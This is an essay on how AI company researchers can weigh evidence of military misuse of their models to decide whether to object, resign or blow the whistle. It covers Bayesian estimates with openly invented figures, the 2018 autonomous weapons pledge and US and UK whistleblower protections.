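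The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (ACM, 2018) sets different standards for different steps. Computing professionals must report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm", so a reasonable suspicion is enough to raise a problem at work. If leaders do nothing, whistleblowing may be necessary, but only after careful assessment, because a misguided report can itself do harm. An employee may disclose confidential evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, but only to "appropriate authorities", which probably excludes journalists. The code doesn't forbid work on weapons. Where harm is an intended part of a system, the people responsible must make sure it is ethically justified, so an engineer who builds targeting software still has to decide whether the war is ethically justified.

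### Why leaving needs less proof than an accusation

A researcher needs much better evidence to accuse her company publicly than to resign. If she resigns over a false suspicion, she mostly harms herself, but wrongly accusing the company of helping to bomb a clinic harms her colleagues and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. Similarly, a customer who suspects that a restaurant's kitchen is dirty can eat somewhere else, but she needs much better evidence before she tells a newspaper that the restaurant poisons people, because the owner could lose his business over a mistake.

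Many philosophers think employees owe their firms some loyalty, so that going public is wrong unless something outweighs that loyalty. Others think a job is only an exchange of labour for money. On either view, a researcher who resigns with proper notice needs little justification, since the company has no right to keep her.

A researcher who does safety work that nobody else would do can harm other people by leaving, so she needs more than a passing doubt to justify it. She also needs evidence for any accusation in her resignation letter. The published contract is enough if she writes that she disagrees with its terms, but she needs documents or reliable witnesses to write that an army used the model in a massacre.

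### Five kinds of evidence

The weakest of the five signs is **the loss of binding limits**, because it shows that a customer is allowed to do something, not that it will. The Pentagon now wants an any-lawful-use clause in all its AI contracts, so a company's acceptance of the clause reveals little about how the Pentagon plans to use that company's model. But losing a limit can make wrongful use more likely, because an officer no longer has to ask anyone's permission. A researcher should read the wording of limits closely, since "should not" can replace "shall not" without anyone announcing that the limit is no longer binding.

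An army's refusal to be audited is somewhat stronger evidence if the company made a reasonable offer, such as sending an inspector with security clearance. The army has less reason to reject that inspector than a software firm's ordinary staff. If the company never asked for an audit, that is evidence only about the company.

A weakened internal check is a milder sign of the same sort. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* described worries in August 2026 that Google's 90-person AI responsibility team would lose access and independence when the company moved it from DeepMind to global affairs. Companies reorganise for many reasons, so a researcher would learn more by asking which reviews the team could no longer carry out.

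Sofia Liguori treats the first two signs as a pattern. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she objects that companies are giving away the technology without restrictions and also "giving away any monitoring power". The combination is worse than either alone, because a company that sets no limits but monitors use might still notice an atrocity and protest, while one that sets limits but can't monitor use can at least hope that its customer respects them.

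**False statements by management** matter mainly because they undermine other evidence. Suppose a researcher thinks there is only a 20% chance of wrongful use, largely because her director told her that no customer uses the model for targeting. If she learns that he knew this was false, she has to redo her estimate without his assurances. But a failed prediction isn't necessarily a lie. The managers who told Alex Turner that Google wouldn't sign an unrestricted deal may have believed it. A lie can also have an ordinary motive, such as protecting a price negotiation.

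A manager can mislead staff by leaving things out. Liguori says that an outside consultancy warned Google that Project Nimbus might facilitate human rights violations and recommended against providing AI tools. If so, executives who later described the contract as harmless without mentioning the warning misled employees. But this would not show what the Israeli government did with the tools.

**A credible report of wrongful use** is much stronger evidence. The best reports rest on documents or on several people who didn't hear the story from each other, and they name a unit, a system and a date. A researcher should check what a report establishes, because headline writers often confuse "the army used the model in this war" with the stronger claim that "the army used the model to choose this clinic". Her employer's reaction is also evidence. If the company denies one detail and won't discuss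 the rest, some of the report is probably true.

**A direct request to help** is the strongest evidence, because the researcher learns the purpose firsthand. If her manager asks her to make a model rank the people at a protest by how much they dislike the government, she doesn't need to estimate how likely harmful use is. Most requests are vaguer, such as "reduce refusals for this customer". She should then ask to see the refused prompts, or at least a description of them, since choosing not to find out would be wilful ignorance. If nobody will tell her, she can decline the task for that reason alone.

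### From 20% to 94%

A researcher can use Bayes' rule to combine the signs. She starts with the odds that her model serves a wrongful use, which are the chance that it does divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20% chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. For each new piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is her estimate of how many times more likely she would be to see that evidence if the wrongful use were real than if it weren't.

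Suppose a researcher thinks a company would drop its limits in 60% of cases where a customer wanted the model for something wrong, and in 20% of other cases. Dropped limits then have a likelihood ratio of 3. The table also includes a refused audit and a well-sourced report. All the figures are invented.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 0.25 | 20% |
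| The company removes its limits | 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| The customer refuses an audit | 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| A well-sourced report appears | 10 | 15 | 94% |

She can multiply the ratios like this only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both assuming the wrongful use is real and assuming it isn't. Removed limits and refused audits often aren't independent, because both can come from the same negotiation. If every customer that rejects limits also rejects audits, the refusal adds no information, so her estimate should stay at 43%, and the report would then raise it to 88%. Two newspaper reports may also rely on the same leaked memo. If she counted them separately, with a ratio of 10 each, one document would raise her estimate to more than 99%.

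The ratios are guesses, and someone who wants to stay can guess low. Writing them down still helps, because a colleague can then ask why a refused audit counts for 2 and not for 5. It also helps to choose them before the evidence arrives. If a researcher decides in January that a credible report would count for 10, she will find it harder to count it as 2 in May, when the report is about her own employer.

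On a classified network, the report may never come. People with access to the network need security clearance and may go to prison if they talk, and the victims of a strike can't tell which software was used to target them. In this example, the researcher's confidence would stop rising at 60% however badly the army behaved, so if she had decided to leave only at 90%, she would never leave. She needs a threshold that the evidence available to her could meet.

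### Where to put the threshold

The right threshold depends on what she would contribute and what she would give up. Suppose she is willing to weigh harm against good. The expected harm she answers for is the probability of wrongful use, times how bad it would be, times the size of her contribution. She should leave when this exceeds the extra good she does by staying, compared with her next-best job. The threshold is therefore:

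Probability at which to leave = extra good from staying ÷ (harm × contribution)

The table measures harm and good on the same invented scale.

| Case | Harm | Contribution | Extra good | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining researcher | 100 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 50% |
| The same researcher, with harm twice as bad | 200 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 25% |
| The same researcher, doing valuable safety work | 100 | 0.05 | 6 | None |
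| Engineer who alters filters for the military | 100 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6% |

The pretraining researcher should stay if her estimate is 43% and leave if it is 60%, so her decision depends on whether the refused audit was separate evidence. The filter engineer's starting estimate of 20% is already above her threshold for leaving. If the researcher's safety work is worth 6, the formula gives a threshold of 120%, so no evidence of this particular harm would justify leaving. That result should make her doubt her estimate of the good she does, which is the easiest number in the table to inflate.

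The formula suits remote contributions, where most people accept that some weighing is reasonable. Oderberg and Watt would not apply it to an act that is itself part of the wrong, such as choosing which civilians to bomb.

### What to do with the evidence

At 6%, the filter engineer should stop altering filters, but she doesn't necessarily have to resign. She might move to another team instead. Weak evidence can justify a response less drastic than leaving the company.

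| Evidence | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A rumour or a vague contract | Ask which limits bind and who reviews military use | Object in writing |
| Binding limits removed | Object, with colleagues if possible | Refuse work on the military version |
| Reasonable audit refused | Refuse that work and ask for a transfer | Leave if the probability passes her threshold |
| A manager's lie about military use | Ask for a written correction | Leave if she stayed because she trusted him |
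| A well-sourced report | Ask for an investigation with a date | Leave |
| A request to help with the wrong | Refuse at once | Leave if the company insists |

A researcher doesn't have to work through the list in order before resigning. De George wants an engineer to exhaust internal channels before going public, but a researcher can resign without the board's permission. Telling a manager the real reason is still worthwhile, because the company might fix the problem and because her colleagues may otherwise hear a false reason.

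A transfer helps only if the new team's work stays out of the military model. Moving from filters to pretraining would reduce an engineer's contribution, and moving to a weather forecasting project might end it. Neither move would satisfy someone who, like Liguori, objects to making the company look good.

Speaking publicly needs the most care, and the proof needed depends on the claim. Anyone may criticise a published clause, and David Parnas needed no secret information to criticise the missile shield. But an employee who says her company has misled the public should have documents, and she should ask what the public could do with them.

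### Deciding in advance

Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project to deter a German bomb and left when he heard that there wasn't one. A researcher can choose this kind of exit condition before anything has gone wrong.

The best reason for a researcher to write down in advance what would make her leave is that companies usually change gradually. Suppose a lab sells a model for planning deliveries, then for summarising intelligence, then for proposing targets that an officer reviews for ten minutes. Two years later the review takes twenty seconds. At each step the researcher compares the new use with the last one and finds it only slightly worse. A written condition makes her compare the new use with what she thought acceptable when she started.

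Shares also make it tempting to delay leaving. AI companies commonly pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments. If a researcher receives $1.2 million of shares over four years, $75,000 vests each quarter. Whenever she considers leaving, she can collect another $75,000 by waiting three months at most, and the company may grant her more shares before the four years are up. Loyalty has a similar effect, because a colleague is almost always in the middle of a difficult project and would have to manage without her. Turner argues that a principle is something a person commits to beforehand so that she can't talk herself out of it later.

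There are good arguments against committing in advance to leave if a particular condition is met. The condition can be met for a harmless reason. A researcher who vows to leave if her company drops its ban on autonomous weapons would have to go even if a new treaty had made the ban unnecessary. Managers who know about the condition can also avoid triggering it, perhaps by keeping the ban but making it unenforceable. The condition may be met just when she could do the most good by staying, for example because Congress has asked her to testify. And she may come to treat anything that doesn't meet the condition as acceptable, and so ignore something terrible that she hadn't foreseen.

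She can meet most of these objections by treating the condition as a strong presumption that she should leave. Once the condition is met, she leaves by a fixed date unless she can explain to a friend outside the company what has changed since she wrote it. "I'll leave if they go too far" is useless, because she can always say they haven't. "I'll leave within three months if we sell to an army with no binding limit on autonomous weapons and no cleared inspector" is much better, because she could find out whether it had happened without seeing any classified prompts.

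### The pledge of 2018

Thousands of AI researchers have made a public promise that might serve as a condition for leaving. Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) say that they will "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons, which the pledge describes as selecting and engaging targets without human intervention. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge that July, about 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed, including Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk. The total is now 5,218. The institute did not name Google among the signers, but Google's longtime chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed.

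The pledge is narrow. It doesn't cover surveillance or a model that proposes targets for an officer to approve. A signer could help build missile defences, at least those that shoot only at missiles, because the pledge rests on the principle that nobody should delegate "the decision to take a human life" to a machine. But signers agreed to the word "support" as well as "participate", and "support" is broad.

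Whether a contract allowing any lawful use breaks the promise depends on what the supplier knows about the customer. Suppose a landowner in a country where fox hunting is legal promises never to support it. A hunting club then insists that she remove the ban on hunting from her lease, and she rents it her fields for any lawful use. Even if nobody ever kills a fox there, she has broken her promise, because she has agreed to support hunting whenever her tenant likes. She would have kept her promise if she had rented the fields to a school on the same terms.

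The evidence suggests that the Pentagon wants the option of using Gemini in autonomous weapons. American law does not ban such weapons, and by the time Google signed, everyone in the industry knew that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing to allow its models to be used in them. Turner adds that in 2026 the Pentagon asked for more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. A defender of the contract can say that the Pentagon objected to suppliers' vetoes in general and may never put Gemini in a weapon, and that Google's reported terms state that Gemini "should not" be used in one without appropriate human oversight. But if the Pentagon had no wish to use Gemini that way, it would have lost little by accepting "shall not".

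On balance, a signer who negotiated or approved such a contract broke the pledge, even if nobody ever builds the weapon. Musk's position is no easier than that of Google's leaders, since his company SpaceX has its own classified agreement. The case is less clear for a pretraining researcher who signed in 2018 and had no say in the contract. Her work supports whatever the model does, but if that were enough to break the pledge, she would also break it by improving a programming language that weapons engineers use. The contract gives her a reason to press for a binding ban and, if she can't get one, to leave or publicly withdraw her signature. A researcher who studies proteins at the same company has probably kept the pledge.

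The pledge's main advantage as an exit condition is that signers can apply it even when the work is on a classified network. They made a promise about their own conduct, so they can check it against a contract without waiting for news of a strike. But the pledge doesn't mention resignation, set a deadline, or define what counts as support. A signer who wants to stay can therefore decide that her employer hasn't quite crossed the line, and nobody has the authority to overrule her.

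### Contracts, the law and visas

An employee who is sure of her evidence may still be unable to share it safely, and the first obstacle is often a contract. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. Someone who plans to speak should show a lawyer any exit papers before signing them, and should not assume that her vested shares are safe.

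American law protects researchers unevenly. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch report that, as of August 2026, there was no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies, and most state laws protected only people who report violations of the law. Those state laws are little use to someone who objects to a lawful contract. California's AI safety law goes further, but only for risks of catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A strike that killed 20 people would fall below that threshold. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees who qualify.

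Sayidali and colleagues think the strongest proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security, public health or public safety, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither text would clearly help a researcher worried about civilians abroad, because a court might take "public safety" to mean the safety of Americans.

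Staff at companies with Pentagon contracts have another option that few of them may know about. A federal defence contracting law forbids reprisals against contractors' employees who report a breach of law connected with a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. To be protected, they have to report to Congress, an inspector general or one of a few other listed recipients, and the law has an exception for work with intelligence agencies.

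Whom a worker tells matters under other laws too. *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (Politics and Rights Review, 2026) objects that American workers can lose their protection by telling the wrong audience. An employee who emails the same document to an inspector general and to a reporter may be protected for the first email but not the second. New York's attorney general has made one official channel easier to use by inviting AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wish, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

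Disclosing classified information is far more dangerous, since an employee who gives it to a journalist can go to prison. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, calls unauthorised disclosure of state secrets a form of "political vigilantism", but thinks it can be justified if the discloser acts with restraint and reveals something the public ought to know and debate. Few researchers at AI companies will face that choice, because few have access to classified information. Their objections usually concern contract terms, company promises and what a manager said in a meeting.

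In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced limits on non-disclosure agreements in November 2026, but they would protect victims of crime and workplace harassment. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) reports the argument of Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, that AI insiders need protection too, because parliaments, courts and the press are all outside the companies. Liguori took a risk by criticising Google before it promised not to enforce its lifetime ban, and a colleague with less money or a weaker case might sensibly have waited.

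Martin (2025), in *Don't blow the whistle!*, argues that official protection for whistleblowers often fails in practice and that workers would do better to learn how to confront wrongdoing without exposing themselves. Even under a good law, a company seldom admits that it fired someone for objecting, and a court case can last longer than the worker's savings. This is another reason why leaving needs less proof than speaking out. A researcher can resign without giving a reason, and then whistleblowing law hardly matters to her.

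For a foreign researcher, the order of events can matter as much as the evidence. If she has an American H-1B visa, she has 60 days to find a new sponsor after she resigns or is fired. She can avoid most of the danger by arranging the next job first. But she may have to keep her objections to herself until then, because her employer may fire her if she protests openly.
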